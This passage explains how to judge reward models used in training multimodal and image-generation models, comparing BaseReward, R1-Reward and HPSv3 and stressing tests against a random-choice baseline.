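BaseReward did better than R1-Reward on seven of the nine measures in the full comparison, mostly by about a point. A developer who looked only at Multimodal RewardBench would have picked R1-Reward. R1-Reward was also slow, because ranking eight answers required 56 comparisons, each with written reasoning.

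Both judges slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, while the exact-match rule raised it but made conversation worse. The combination did best on most measures. It gave a full reward for a correct final answer and otherwise used BaseReward's score, mapped to between 0 and 1. Where a program can check the answer, a judge is most useful for cases the program can't settle.

Su and colleagues' judge also shows that two judges can agree with people about equally often but differ in usefulness. It matched people's choices between images 66.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% for HPSv3. But when they used judges to choose among 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, their judge's choices had the right objects, colours, counts and positions 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next-best judge. Their judge also did best when they used the judges to train image generators. A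 generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black when prompted for a flat logo on a white background.

A developer therefore needs to test a candidate judge on outputs from the model that the judge will help train, and to compare the results with those from random choice. Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation on pairs of its own answers. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a judge chose the preferred answer, to 41.4% when automatic checks chose it, and to 41.2% when it was chosen at random. Most of the improvement did not require a judge, so without the same control it is hard to credit the text-trained judge with the gains from preference training on molecules.
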